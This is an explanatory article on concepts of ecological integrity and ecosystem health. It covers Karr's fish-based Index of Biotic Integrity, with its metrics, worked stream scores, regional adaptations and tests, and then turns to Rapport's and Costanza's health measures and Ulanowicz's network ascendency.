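# Indices of ecological integrity and ecosystem health, and their critics

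## What ecological integrity and ecosystem health mean

Ecologists, conservation agencies and lawmakers use the terms ecological integrity and ecosystem health to describe the condition of an ecosystem, which is the living things of a place and the soil, water and air they depend on. Roughly, an ecosystem has integrity if it still has the species and natural processes that belong to its region, and it is healthy if it keeps working and can recover from damage. To judge the condition of a river or forest, biologists sample it, compare the results with what they would expect without human disturbance, and often reduce the comparison to a score. The best-known score is the Index of Biotic Integrity, which the American ecologist James Karr introduced in 1981 to assess streams by their fish. Researchers have since adapted it to other animals and to rivers in Europe, Asia and South America.

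Some critics of these scores object that a single number obscures what matters, some that the standard of comparison is an unacknowledged value judgement, and some that an ecosystem is not the kind of thing that can be whole or healthy. Much of the argument is about what "integrity" and "health" mean.

### Where the words come from

In *The Land Ethic*, the American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold (1949) judged an action right or wrong by whether it helps to protect the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community, meaning the soils, waters, plants and animals of a place. He did not define integrity, but he came closest when discussing Wisconsin's 22,000 native higher plants and animals. He doubted that more than 5 percent of them had any economic use, but argued that the rest still had a claim to continue because the community's stability depends on its integrity. Integrity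 here seems to mean that the community still has all its members.

Aldo Leopold defined health as "the capacity of the land for self-renewal" but did not define integrity. He also described a region that had kept its health and lost much of its integrity, though he did not put it that way. Since Caesar's time, Western Europe had lost some of its large animals, turned swampy forest into meadow and plowland, and taken in many foreign plants and animals. Yet the soil was still fertile, with some help from imported nutrients, the waters flowed normally, and the new arrangement seemed to last. In the American Southwest, by contrast, grazing had set off a spiral in which the loss of plants caused erosion, which then killed more plants.

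The word integrity entered American law with the *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972*, now better known as the Clean Water Act, in which the U.S. Congress set out to "restore and maintain the chemical, physical, and biological integrity of the Nation's waters". The act defines nineteen terms, including "person" and "ocean", but not integrity. The only definition that uses the word is that of pollution, which is the "man-made or man-induced alteration" of the integrity of water. Under this definition, a natural flood or drought is not pollution, however destructive it is.

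The legislators left a few hints about what they meant by "integrity". According to the Congressional Record, the Senate's Committee on Public Works wanted to restore the "natural chemical, physical, and biological integrity" of the waters, but the final objective omitted the word "natural". A House report also used the word, describing integrity as a condition that maintains the "natural structure and function of ecosystems". The U.S. Supreme Court later quoted this description in *United States v. Riverside Bayview Homes, Inc.* (1985).

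The term "biological integrity" was still too vague to enforce. In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called experts together to discuss it, and EPA's *Biological Integrity*, a web page on the term's history, gives two definitions that came up at the meeting. John Cairns proposed that a community has integrity when it maintains a structure and function "characteristic of a particular locale or deemed satisfactory to society". David Frey proposed that it has integrity only when its composition and diversity are comparable to those of the region's natural habitats. A reservoir full of introduced bass could have integrity under the second half of Cairns's definition, as long as the public was content with it, but not under Frey's. Karr (1991), in *Biological Integrity*, judged that no clear definition came out of the meeting.

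### Karr and Dudley's definition, phrase by phrase

The lasting definition follows Frey and came out of an argument about farm runoff. Karr and Dudley (1981), in *Ecological perspective on water quality goals*, disputed the assumption that controlling soil erosion is enough to give farming districts good streams. They argued that the living community could decline for reasons other than the physical and chemical quality of the water. A US Fish and Wildlife Service survey, which Karr cited ten years later, supports their argument. Among degraded stretches of stream, it found chemical problems in 56 percent, damaged physical habitat in 49 percent and altered flow in 67 percent. At that time, no EPA program dealt with habitat or flow.

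Karr and Dudley defined biological integrity as "the capability of supporting and maintaining a balanced, integrated, adaptive community of organisms" whose "species composition, diversity, and functional organization" are "comparable to that of natural habitat of the region". Angermeier and Karr repeated this definition in *Biological Integrity versus Biological Diversity as Policy Directives* (1994). EPA treats it as the working definition, and nearly every phrase in it affects how one measures integrity.

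Integrity is the capability of supporting and maintaining life, so a list of what lives in a river today does not prove that the river has it. In the Pacific Northwest, for example, hatcheries rather than rivers maintain salmon stocks, and people do little to restore the rivers.

"Balanced," "integrated" and "adaptive" are the hardest words to define, and Karr's index does not measure any of them separately. Leopold had already complained that the phrase "balance of nature" poorly describes what little ecologists know about how land works. "Integrated" is easier to defend, since species that evolved together are not a random collection, although Angermeier and Karr concede that integration is often loose above the level of a single population. "Adaptive" at least makes clear that the community may change.

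*Species composition, diversity, and functional organization* refer to which species are present, how varied they are, and how they fit together, for instance who eats whom. Frey's version had the first two, and Karr and Dudley added the third. Species can change without a matching change in function. Angermeier and Karr cite experiments in which ecologists acidified whole lakes or enriched them with nutrients. The mix of species changed sooner, and recovered more slowly, than processes such as plant growth and nutrient cycling. A likely reason is that several species can do the same job, so a lake may function much as before even after losing some of its native species, a loss that measuring only function would miss.

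"Comparable to" does not mean identical to. Populations die out locally and others recolonize, and one species may replace another if both are native to the region. Angermeier and Karr count these changes as a loss of integrity only if the processes behind them have been impaired.

The phrase "natural habitat of the region" sets the baseline against which a system is compared. "Of the region" is the less controversial part. A healthy stream in Tennessee has more fish species than one in Nebraska, and some western rivers naturally carry more heavy metal than EPA's standards permit, so streams that nobody has harmed would fail a single national standard. Most of the later trouble comes from "natural." Karr uses it to mean under little or no human influence, and he based the standard on what evolution had produced in the region.

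Biological integrity concerns only the living community. With chemical and physical integrity added, it becomes ecological integrity, the wider term.

### Why a healthy farm lacks integrity

If integrity means closeness to natural habitat, most of the land where people live and grow food has lost it. Karr (1996) accepted this in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*. Feeding and housing the 5.7 billion people then alive had altered the planet too much for a general return to pre-industrial conditions, and he thought integrity was unlikely to return to much of it. He therefore proposed a different goal, health, for land under crops, managed timber or cities. Health requires that the use of a site not degrade the site for future use or degrade places beyond it.

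A grain farm on former prairie passes both tests, and so is healthy, if the farmer keeps the soil in place and fertile, draws no more groundwater than the rain replaces, and lets no silt or fertilizer run into the creek. It still has almost no integrity, because a crop has replaced the prairie plants and most of the animals that lived among them. Better farming would not change that as long as the land remained a farm. In Karr's view, most modern farming fails the tests for health as well.

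Karr's idea of health changed over time. In 1986 he and four colleagues called a biological system healthy when it realizes its inherent potential, is stable, can repair itself, and needs only "minimal external support for management". A grain field could hardly qualify, because it stops being a grain field once nobody sows it. Ten years later he allowed for healthy land use "with or without active management". This change allows a farm to count as healthy, but it also makes health closer to a property of how people use an ecosystem than of the ecosystem itself. Minshall makes a similar distinction in *Bringing Biology Back into Water Quality Assessments*, where integrity concerns whether a system is intact or restorable, and health concerns the management of sites that people have modified. Other ecologists use health mainly to mean that a system is productive, organized and resilient.

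The distinction creates two goals for a landscape, and someone has to decide which goal applies to which land. Karr had no formula for this. He noted that the World Commission on Environment and Development had recommended protecting 12 percent of the land, said this seemed inadequate, and left open whether the share should differ between deserts, forests and grasslands.

### Why more species can mean less integrity

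People also confuse integrity with biodiversity, the variety of life at every level from genes to ecosystems. Angermeier and Karr write that diversity concerns the items present, such as species or genes, while integrity also includes the processes that produce and maintain them. They add that only integrity depends on where the items came from. A botanical garden may contain more kinds of plants than a nearby forest, but it has no integrity in this sense because gardeners, not evolution, assembled the collection.

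Alien species show most clearly how integrity differs from diversity. If someone releases two foreign fish species into a lake with ten native ones, integrity drops immediately, but the number of species rises to twelve and stays there unless the newcomers eat the natives. Even without introduced species, diversity can rise while integrity falls, as in Angermeier and Karr's example of Florida's Apalachicola estuary. Human activity upstream reduced the flow of fresh water, which made the estuary saltier and increased the number of fish species. But the estuary became less productive and lost its value as a nursery for young fish. A manager who wanted diversity would leave the estuary alone, while one who wanted integrity would restore the fresh water and accept fewer species.

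An alien species lowers integrity partly by definition, because the standard of comparison is the native community. Whether a particular newcomer does any harm is a separate question that requires evidence. Angermeier and Karr want to exclude species introduced by humans from counts of biodiversity. If everyone did this, the two foreign fish would not add to the lake's diversity, and integrity and biodiversity would conflict less often. The Apalachicola example would probably still hold, provided the extra fish came from the neighboring sea.

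### The four choices behind every measure

To turn any of these definitions into a measurement, somebody has to decide which unit to assess, which attributes to measure, what baseline to compare them with, and how to combine the results.

The choice of ecological unit can become a legal question. In *Riverside Bayview*, a developer had begun to fill 80 acres of marshy land near Lake St. Clair in Michigan for housing. The Army Corps of Engineers treated the marsh as part of the nation's waters, although groundwater kept it wet, not flooding from the lake. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the Corps. Justice White observed that "shallows, marshes, mudflats, swamps, bogs" may lie between open water and dry land, and that where the water ends is far from obvious. Ecologists have the same difficulty. Angermeier and Karr admit that the limits of a community or an ecosystem are often arbitrary,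 though a river basin, such as that of the Chesapeake Bay, has a boundary that can be traced.

Nobody can measure every attribute of an ecosystem, so Karr recommends tracking four: the number of species, which species they are, the health of individual animals, and the structure of the food web. In practice, biologists measure species far more often than processes, because species respond sooner to damage and are cheaper to monitor. Ohio's environmental agency estimated that judging one discharger's effect on a stream cost $3,700 using fish and at least $8,616 using water chemistry.

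The baseline may be a set of little-disturbed sites, a period in the past, or a condition that people have agreed to aim for. Even after reference sites are chosen, someone must decide how closely other sites have to match them. Ohio sampled its least-disturbed streams in 1983 and 1984, and the project first took their median as the attainable condition. The state later lowered the standard for its warmwater streams to the 25th percentile, which reduced the share of reference streams that would fail from about half to about a quarter.

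Researchers must decide whether to report each measurement separately or merge them, and what weights to use if they merge them. Karr's index is the sum of grades for twelve attributes of the fish community. He compared this to a doctor's battery of tests, and warned that good health "is not a simple function of those metrics".

Forty-five years after Karr and Dudley's definition, ecologists agree more on what ecological integrity means than on how to measure it. In *Monitoring ecological integrity to guide ecosystem restoration*, a review prepared for a conference, Weissgerber and five colleagues (2026) find three elements that recur in current definitions: the ecosystem's composition, structure and function; a reference condition; and resilience, the ability to withstand disturbance or recover from it. The first two are recognizable from Karr and Dudley's definition. Resilience is close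 to what Leopold called health, so the distinction Karr drew between integrity and health in 1996 has become less clear.

The methods vary much more. Some researchers examine the ecosystem itself, and others infer its integrity from the absence of human pressures. The choice depends a good deal on scale. For a single site, researchers can survey what lives there in the field, but for a continent they rely on satellite images and indirect measures of human pressure. Weissgerber and colleagues note that monitoring becomes easier but less ecologically specific as the area grows. They trace the mismatch between broad definitions and narrow indicators partly to unclear concepts and partly to cost, missing data and the demands of policy. Researchers who infer integrity from a map of human pressure also assume that a place people have left alone still has its native life, which a fish survey can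 test.

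## How Karr's Index of Biotic Integrity scores a stream

### Why Karr used fish

After Congress passed the 1972 act, the agencies that monitored American rivers mostly measured pollutants one at a time and compared each with a limit. They often based the limit on tests of acute toxicity, which measure how much of a substance kills an animal quickly. In *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (1981), Karr listed what this approach misses. Limits for single pollutants don't reflect the combined effects of several, or the harm from doses that stunt growth or prevent breeding without killing. Sampling can miss a brief spill that passes between visits. Chemical tests also don't detect physical changes, such as a straightened channel or the diversion of half a stream's water.

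A fish has to live with all of these at once. Karr, Fausch and colleagues (1986), in *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters*, add that many fish live for years and range over long stretches of river, so one day's catch reflects conditions at other times and places. Most of Karr's reasons for using fish were practical. Biologists already knew what most North American fish eat and how they breed. A technician can learn to identify most of them on the bank and put them back, whereas identifying diatoms (microscopic algae) and bottom-dwelling invertebrates takes specialists and long hours in a laboratory. Fish live in all but the most polluted streams, and the public cares about them.

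Karr conceded that fish move around, that every net catches some species better than others, and that field crews are expensive. He wrote that a program would ideally sample several groups of organisms. He also meant the index as a first screening, after which someone would investigate the cause wherever the fish scored poorly.

Ecologists already used the diversity index to describe a community. It combines the number of species with how evenly individuals are spread among them. Karr rejected it because it ignores which species are present. A stream could lose a bass species and gain a carp species without any change in the index. Karr and colleagues also point out that damage can raise diversity if it replaces a community of many species, some of them rare, with a few species in roughly equal numbers.

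### The twelve metrics and their grades

Karr chose twelve metrics. Five are counts of species: all species in the sample, darters, suckers, sunfish, and "intolerant" species, which disappear first when people disturb a stream. Darters are small relatives of the perch that feed and breed on the stream bed, so they suffer when silt covers it. Suckers also feed on the bottom and live long enough to reflect several years of conditions. Sunfish depend on pools.

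Two more metrics are the percentages of green sunfish and of hybrids in the catch, both of which should be low. Green sunfish are hardy and often take over in damaged streams, and Karr treated a share above 20 percent as a sign of degradation. Hybrids become more common when species can no longer spawn in separate places.

Three metrics measure what the fish eat, which Karr used as a substitute for how much a stream produces because measuring production is slow and expensive. The first two are the share of omnivores and the share of minnows that eat insects. As a stream declines, insects become a less reliable food, and omnivores, which can also eat plants, replace those minnows. A stream that loses its insects therefore tends to score worse on both. The third is the share of top carnivores such as smallmouth bass and walleye. The last two metrics in the index are the number of fish caught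 and the share with disease, tumors, damaged fins or other anomalies.

For each metric, a biologist compares the sample with what an undisturbed stream of that kind should contain and gives it a minus, a zero or a plus. Karr converted these to grades of 1, 3 and 5, values he said he had assigned "arbitrarily", and added them up. Because the twelve grades are all odd, the total is always an even number from 12 to 60, so only 25 scores are possible.

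The numbers used for the grades are arbitrary, but grades of 0, 1 and 2 would rank all streams in the same order. The ranking does depend on making the steps between grades equal and giving every metric the same weight. For example, a stream's score falls by four points if all its sucker species disappear, and by the same amount if its fish have an outbreak of tumors.

Karr then divided the scores into classes, which he and his colleagues adjusted slightly in 1986.

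| Class | Score, 1981 | Score, 1986 | Typical fish community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 57–60 | 58–60 | All the species expected for the region and stream size, including the most intolerant |
| Good | 48–52 | 48–52 | Somewhat fewer species, with the most intolerant ones missing |
| Fair | 39–44 | 40–44 | Fewer intolerant species, more omnivores, few old predators |
| Poor | 28–35 | 28–34 | Mostly omnivores and hardy species, often with hybrids and diseased fish |
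| Very Poor | 23 or less | 12–22 | Few fish, mostly introduced or hardy, many of them diseased |

A sixth class covers streams where repeated sampling finds no fish. Karr left gaps between the classes to make biologists look at the individual metrics before deciding whether a stream with a score of 46 is Fair or Good. He called the limits tentative and hesitated to publish them because he feared that people would accept them uncritically.

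Karr called defining the baseline "a key problem". Headwaters naturally have fewer species than the river downstream, and cold streams have fewer than warm ones, so nine species may be plenty in one place and a bad sign in another. In 1981 he could not give exact thresholds for every metric. He relied on the judgment of a competent biologist who knew the local fish, so two biologists could grade the same catch differently.

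### Three streams, metric by metric

Karr's examples, all from headwater streams, show how the scoring works. Station 6 and Wertz Woods are in the Black Creek watershed in Indiana, a farming district where most streams have been reshaped to drain cropland. The Wertz Woods stretch runs through a small woodlot and still had its natural channel. Jordan Creek is in east-central Illinois. The table lists what the crews caught at each site, with Karr's grade in parentheses.

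| Metric | Station 6 | Wertz Woods | Jordan Creek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 6 (3) | 9 (5) | 18 (5) |
| Darter species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | 3 (5) |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (5) |
| Sucker species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | 3 (5) |
| Intolerant species | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 4 (5) |
| Green sunfish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Hybrids | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Fish caught | 63 (3) | 122 (5) | 153 (5) |
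| Omnivores | 57% (1) | 16% (5) | 5% (5) |
| Insect-eating minnows | 43% (5) | 66% (5) | 42% (5) |
| Top carnivores | 0% (1) | 0% (1) | 3% (3) |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| **Score** | **32 (Poor)** | **44 (Fair)** | **58 (Excellent)** |

The two Indiana sites are 12 points apart. Four of those points come from omnivores. At Station 6, 36 of the 63 fish were bluntnose or fathead minnows, which eat almost anything, against 20 of 122 at Wertz Woods. The other eight come from one grade's difference in each of four metrics: species, fish caught, darters and suckers. (The 66 percent for insect-eating minnows at Wertz Woods seems to be a slip, since Karr's species list gives 98 of 122 fish, or 80 percent. The grade is 5 either way.)

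Some of these points look doubtful. The only darter at Wertz Woods was the johnny darter and the only sucker was the white sucker, and Karr ranked each as the hardiest of its family. He remarked that johnny darters without any other darters suggest a degraded stream, but he did not make this a criterion, so the site gained two points for its johnny darters.

Each of the three streams also received the full 15 points for having no green sunfish, hybrids or diseased fish. Those points made up nearly half of Station 6's total. These metrics mainly separate bad streams from very bad ones. The Little Calumet River near Chicago, where a quarter of the 28 fish caught were green sunfish and some were hybrids, scored 24.

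The best argument for using many metrics comes from two larger streams in the Chicago area. Station 33, on the DuPage River, had 17 species and 223 fish, while Station 86, on the Fox River, had only 13 species and 58 fish. Station 33 ranks higher on both counts, but it scored 28 on the index and Station 86 scored 50. At Station 33, 60 percent of the fish were omnivores, and there were no darters, no intolerant species and no sunfish except green sunfish.

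### Drawing a line for the number of species

Five of the index's twelve metrics depend on the number of species, which rises with the size of the stream. Fausch, Karr and Yant (1984), in *Regional Application of an Index of Biotic Integrity*, used historical records from seven Midwestern watersheds to graph how many species to expect at each stream size, replacing part of the biologist's judgement.

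They measured a stream's size by its order. The smallest streams are first order, two first-order streams join to make a second-order stream, two second-order streams make a third-order stream, and so on. Karr and colleagues demonstrate the method on 72 of the least disturbed sites on the Embarras River in Illinois. They plotted the number of species at each site against its stream order, and the points filled a rough triangle, because small streams never have many species while larger ones may have many or few. They drew a sloping line by eye along the top of the triangle, so that about 95 percent of the sites fell on or below it. They divided the area under this line, called the line of maximum species richness, into three equal bands. A site in the top band scores 5, one in the middle 3, and one in the bottom 1.

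The upper line makes the richest streams the standard, whereas an ordinary regression line would have run through the middle of the points and made the typical stream the standard. On a third-order stream in the Embarras basin, ten or more species earn a 5, four to nine a 3, and fewer than four a 1. Darters, sunfish, suckers and intolerant species each have their own line. The lines also differ between regions. Six wooded watersheds in the eastern Midwest had more species at every stream order than two on the Great Plains.

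Karr and colleagues set fixed thresholds for the metrics measured as percentages of the catch, because these did not seem to vary much with stream size or region. A stream scores 5 on the omnivore metric if omnivores make up less than 20 percent of the catch, and 1 if they make up more than 45 percent. It scores 5 on the top carnivore metric if top carnivores make up more than 5 percent.

Fixed thresholds work badly when the catch is small. Site X, a worked example from the Embarras basin, yielded only 14 fish. Two were smallmouth bass, so top carnivores made up 14 percent of the catch, which earned full marks for that metric. Karr and colleagues warn that stocking a stream with predators would have the same effect for a while. Nobody had recorded hybrids or disease at the site, and their rule was to award a 5 for each missing metric, which added ten points. Site X scored 32, the same as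 Station 6, though the two sites had different faults. If each missing metric had received a 3, the score would have been 28, which is still Poor.

Karr and colleagues insisted that the new rules did not replace the biologist. They warned against leaving the calculation to a computer program, and wrote that the scores "have no absolute meaning" and only rank sites against one another. They thought one could compare the classes between regions, but not the numbers.

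### Rebuilding the index for other rivers

By 1986, researchers and agencies in two dozen American states and Canadian provinces had used the index. Anyone using it outside the Midwest had to change it, if only because many rivers have no darters. In *Regional Applications of an Index of Biotic Integrity*, Miller, Angermeier and colleagues (1988) describe early adaptations. Later versions reached other continents. In New Zealand, Bay of Plenty Regional Council's *Development of a Fish Index of Biotic Integrity* draws on 1,942 fish survey records from a single region.

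The first European version of the index was for the Seine and its tributaries. In *Modification of an index of biotic integrity based on fish assemblages*, Oberdorff and Hughes (1992) looked for French equivalents of the American indicator fish. They replaced the metrics for darters, sunfish and suckers with two broader counts, of species that live on the bottom and species that swim in open water, and a metric for young and adult trout or pike. The roach, a common fish that tolerates many pollutants, replaced the green sunfish. They also dropped hybrids, for which they had no data, and added the share of fish that spawn on gravel.

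Oberdorff and Hughes also had to change the scoring criteria. In Karr's index, more fish meant a better stream. On the Seine, the biggest catches came from rather degraded sites full of roach, so they gave the top score to middling catches and a 3 to the largest. They also set a far lower limit for omnivores than the one used in Illinois. To earn a 5, a site had to have less than 1 percent omnivores, not counting roach. The French index shares its design with Karr's, but its criteria differ, so a 40 on the Seine is not equivalent to a 40 in Illinois.

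Oberdorff and Hughes checked how much each metric contributed to the total score. Across 46 samples, the number of species alone accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the score. Adding the share of fish that eat invertebrates, the trout and pike metric, and the share of gravel spawners brought this to 96 percent. This is partly expected, since the score is a sum of grades for these same metrics, but it does suggest that the other metrics added little information about these sites.

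The Ohio River was harder to score because no stretch of it is close to undisturbed. It has 20 high dams and more than 600 licensed discharges along its 1,578 kilometers. In *Development of a Multimetric Index for Assessing the Biological Condition*, Emery, Simon and colleagues (2003) report on 709 sites that crews fished at night with electric current between 1991 and 2001. The team used 318 "least-impacted" sites as its baseline. These had to be at least a kilometer from the restricted areas around dams, 1.6 kilometers downstream of any discharge pipe, and 500 meters from the mouth of any tributary.

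Earlier adapters had relied mostly on expert knowledge, but Emery and colleagues tested 55 candidate metrics. They rejected six because the values hardly varied, twenty because they duplicated other metrics, and sixteen because they did not respond to human disturbance. Only two of the remaining thirteen, the numbers of intolerant species and sucker species, came unchanged from Karr.

Choosing the metrics still took some judgement. The number of species typical of very large rivers was not strongly linked to any measure of habitat or water quality, but the team kept it because it reflected the river's past condition. To deal with small catches, they gave a 1 to every metric based on a proportion if fewer than 50 fish remained after they had excluded hardy, foreign and hybrid fish and a few very abundant schooling species. Two bass in a catch of 14 fish would therefore no longer earn the top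 score.

Ten species had disappeared from the Ohio River. To allow for this, Emery and colleagues drew their lines for species counts through the highest number caught, instead of letting 5 percent of sites lie above the line. This makes the standard somewhat stricter, but a line based on modern catches cannot show how many species the river had before the dams.

### Whether scores follow damage

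The most convincing test of the index was close to an experiment. Copper Slough, a stream in Illinois, received treated sewage disinfected with chlorine. Karr and colleagues report that scores were much lower below the outfall than above it. When the plant stopped adding chlorine, the difference was no longer statistically detectable. The plant then added an expensive further stage of treatment aimed at nitrogen, but the scores did not improve. Chlorine seems to have done most of the damage to the fish.

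The index also responded to non-chemical damage. In 1976, a botched attempt to stabilize the banks upstream of Wertz Woods washed sediment into the woodlot. Scores there fell sharply, then recovered slowly. At Big Ditch, another Illinois stream, three stations below a sewage outfall rated poor to fair. Scores rose further downstream, then fell again at two stations where water quality had recovered but the channel had little habitat for fish.

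Karr and colleagues also compared whole regions. In the Red River watershed in Kentucky, part of which is wilderness, 92 percent of sites rated Good or better. Around Chicago, 90 percent rated Fair or worse. This comparison is an easy test of the index, since almost any sensible measure would separate the two regions.

A finer test came from West Virginia, where Leonard and Orth compared scores with an index of pollution from household sewage and mine drainage. The correlation was −0.55, so scores fell as pollution rose, but with a good deal of scatter. This result is especially useful because most of the other tests came from Karr's own group, working on streams they had known for years. A biologist who knows a stream's history may let it influence the score, though the fixed thresholds of 1984 and 1986 leave less room for this.

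On the Oise, a tributary of the Seine, Oberdorff and Hughes compared fish scores with an official index of water chemistry at eleven stations. The fish index put all but one station in a lower class than the chemical index did. Two stations where polluted tributaries enter the river scored only 20 and 24 on the fish index, although the chemical index rated their water fair. Oberdorff and Hughes conclude that the fish index is more sensitive, since it also responds to dams and altered channels. They may be right, but the disagreement alone does not show which index is correct. They concede that the crews may have sampled the lower river less thoroughly, and at the two worst stations the crews caught only 10 and 20 fish.

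On the Ohio River, scores were significantly lower in the first 500 meters below discharge pipes than at sites away from them, and they recovered over about 300 meters. Emery and colleagues also found lower scores in shallow water over sand and silt than in deeper water over gravel and rock. This second result is harder to interpret because farm erosion puts sand and silt into rivers, but the Ohio's bed also becomes naturally finer downstream. The index may therefore be giving some stretches lower scores because of their geology, and the team recommends calibrating it separately for different habitats. The team also chose the metrics partly because they responded to such disturbances, so these results are a weaker test of the index than results from new sites would be.

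### Whether scores repeat

From repeated sampling, Karr and colleagues concluded that two scores must differ by at least 4 points to show that a site has changed. A one-grade change in each of two metrics is enough to produce that difference. By this rule, the 12-point difference between Station 6 and Wertz Woods is well beyond chance variation, while a stream at the top of Fair, with 44, is only just distinguishable from one at the bottom of Good, with 48.

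The difference may need to be greater in larger streams, in degraded streams, and wherever the sampling is unreliable. At Big Ditch and Jordan Creek, scores at poor sites varied more over time than scores at good ones. Karr and colleagues infer that a single sample is more likely to overrate a poor stream than to underrate a good one, so one encouraging score from a poor stream is weak evidence of recovery.

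Steady scores can be informative too. In the Black Creek watershed, government agencies spent heavily to reduce the effects of farming on the streams. By 1982, most sites still scored close to their average for 1973 to 1980.

Karr and colleagues claimed that the index was repeatable if crews followed careful field methods. But they admitted that nobody had yet worked out how much scores vary because of sampling and how much because of natural events such as droughts.

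### The index today

Karr's 1981 paper has been cited more than 4,500 times, more than any other paper in the journal *Fisheries*, according to Angermeier, Karr and colleagues (2026) in *Igniting the transition from water quality to biological condition and ecological health*. They also describe its broad and continuing influence on how agencies manage natural resources, especially fresh water. Two of the four, Angermeier and Karr, helped write the 1986 manual, so this history comes partly from people who worked on the index.

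State agencies still do the routine sampling. *Changes in Fish Assemblage Status in Ohio's Nonwadeable Rivers and Streams*, by Yoder, Rankin and colleagues, reports that Ohio has sampled the fish of its larger rivers by a standard method since 1979, mainly to see whether pollution control is working. Minnesota surveys its watersheds about every ten years and publishes scores from its long-term stations in an online viewer.

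Minnesota's biologists have found a limit of the method, which Karsten Klimek describes in *In The Current* (2026), the newsletter of the state's pollution control agency. Crews often remove a dam or replace a badly placed culvert in the hope that fish will return upstream. If the sensitive species have already died out downstream, none are left to return, however good the habitat has become. A stream's score can therefore stay low long after people have repaired the damage that lowered it.

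Since 2013 the agency has also sampled fish and invertebrates at 67 stations every other year to learn how much stream communities vary from year to year and to separate the effects of droughts and floods from those of farming, drainage and discharges. Karr and colleagues left this task unfinished in 1986. The agency has more than ten years of data but has only just begun to analyze them.

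## Ecosystem health as vigor, organization and resilience

Karr's index compares a stream's fish with those that natural habitat in the region would support. The main alternative is to judge an ecosystem by how much it produces, how its parts fit together and whether it recovers from shocks. If this worked, a biologist could assess a reservoir or a replanted mine without working out what an undisturbed version would look like.

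### Rapport's signs of distress

David Rapport, an ecologist at the University of Guelph, borrowed his approach from medicine. Rapport (1995) wrote in *Ecosystem Health* that one can look for signs of distress, measure resilience directly, or assess threats that may reduce what an ecosystem supplies to people. He thought this medical approach could help with diagnosis even if an ecosystem is not an organism. Some critics reject the health metaphor altogether.

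Rapport and two colleagues named the "distress syndrome" in 1985. In *How Ecosystems Respond to Stress*, Rapport and Whitford (1999) list its signs: a loss of biodiversity, altered production by plants and animals, more disease, less efficient nutrient recycling, and growing dominance by alien species and by small, short-lived opportunists. They blame four kinds of human pressure: physical alteration, overharvesting, waste, and the introduction of alien species.

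Rapport and Whitford followed these pressures in three very different regions: the Great Lakes, the desert grasslands of North America, and the Kyrönjoki River in Finland. In the grasslands, deep wells let ranchers keep cattle where there had been no permanent water. Overgrazing then led to the loss of plants and soil that Leopold had described, and shrubs such as mesquite spread. In Finland, people drained clay soils that contain sulfides, and the acid runoff killed fish on a large scale.

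Rapport and Whitford were struck by how alike damaged ecosystems look despite their very different histories. But they chose regions that they knew well and that had long records of damage, so their cases cannot show how often an undamaged ecosystem has the same signs. A forest that burned last year may also have few species, most of them short-lived. They answer that a healthy system soon recovers from a fire or flood, while a highly degraded one does not "bounce back" even after the pressure eases. A single survey would therefore often be insufficient for a diagnosis.

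The signs also depend on a comparison. Biodiversity is "reduced" only relative to an earlier or expected level, and calling a species alien assumes a native community, as Karr's definition does.

### Costanza's formula

In 1992 the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed an index that multiplies three quantities:

HI = V × O × R

Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, defines vigor (V) as the system's activity. A common measure is gross primary production, the organic matter that plants and algae make, for example in grams of carbon per square meter per year. Organization (O) reflects the number and diversity of interactions between the system's parts. Resilience (R) is the system's ability to keep its structure and behavior under stress. O and R are unitless indices from 0 to 1, so the score has the same units as V and represents the system's productivity,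 reduced for poor organization and resilience.

Because the formula multiplies vigor, organization and resilience, a system that entirely lacks one of them scores zero. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, name each kind of failure. Systems without vigor, such as ice and rock, are "crystallized". Those without organization, such as overfertilized ponds, are "eutrophic". Those without resilience are "brittle". Farms and plantations come close to this, so the well-run grain farm that Karr counted as healthy would score poorly.

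The units of V make it hard to compare different kinds of ecosystem. Suppose a tundra produces 100 units a year and has perfect scores of 1 for organization and resilience, while a damaged rainforest produces 2,000 units and scores 0.3 on both. The tundra's index is 100 and the rainforest's is 180. Costanza and Mageau recommend their method only for comparing similar ecosystems or tracking one ecosystem over time.

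To estimate resilience, Costanza and Mageau divide the greatest stress from which a system can recover (MS) by the time it takes to recover (RT). Suppose one pond can recover from at most 10 kilograms of phosphorus and takes five months, while another can recover from at most 6 kilograms and takes two months. The ratios are 2 and 3 kilograms per month, so the pond with the lower limit counts as more resilient. The result also depends on the type of stress, since a pond may be resilient to phosphorus but not to heat.

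Researchers find the maximum stress in computer simulations by pushing the system until it fails to recover. For real ecosystems, Costanza and Mageau suggested two substitutes: the ratio of production to respiration, which indicates how much energy is in reserve, and the number of alternative routes through the food web. They had not yet checked whether either substitute tracks MS/RT.

### Organization as a pattern of flows

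Organization is harder to measure than vigor because it depends on which species eat which, and how much. Costanza and Mageau adopted the approach of the ecologist Robert Ulanowicz. *Quantitative methods for ecological network analysis* (Ulanowicz 2004) explains how to build a network of flows. Researchers pick one currency, such as energy or carbon, and estimate how much passes between each pair of species or groups. They can rarely measure all these flows, so they usually multiply each population's biomass by published rates of feeding and respiration, then adjust the flows until inputs and outputs match.

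Let Tij be the flow from i to j, and T the sum of all flows, known as total system throughput. The average mutual information, or AMI, shows how much knowing where a unit of carbon came from tells us about where it goes next:

AMI = Σ (Tij / T) × log₂ [(Tij × T) / (outᵢ × inⱼ)]

Here outᵢ is the total flow out of i, inⱼ is the total flow into j, and the sum covers all links. Multiplying AMI by T gives the ascendency, which combines the size of the flows with their organization.

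Consider a made-up food web in which algae and seagrass each supply 50 units of carbon a day, and snails and isopods (small crustaceans) each eat 50. If neither animal had a preference, each of the four flows would be 25. Suppose instead that the snails take 40 units from the algae and 10 from the seagrass, and the isopods do the reverse. Each large flow is then 1.6 times what it would be without preferences, and each small one is 0.4 times. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 0.678 and −1.322. Weighting them by each flow's share of the total gives

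AMI = 2 × 0.4 × 0.678 − 2 × 0.1 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits

and an ascendency of 100 × 0.278 = 27.8.

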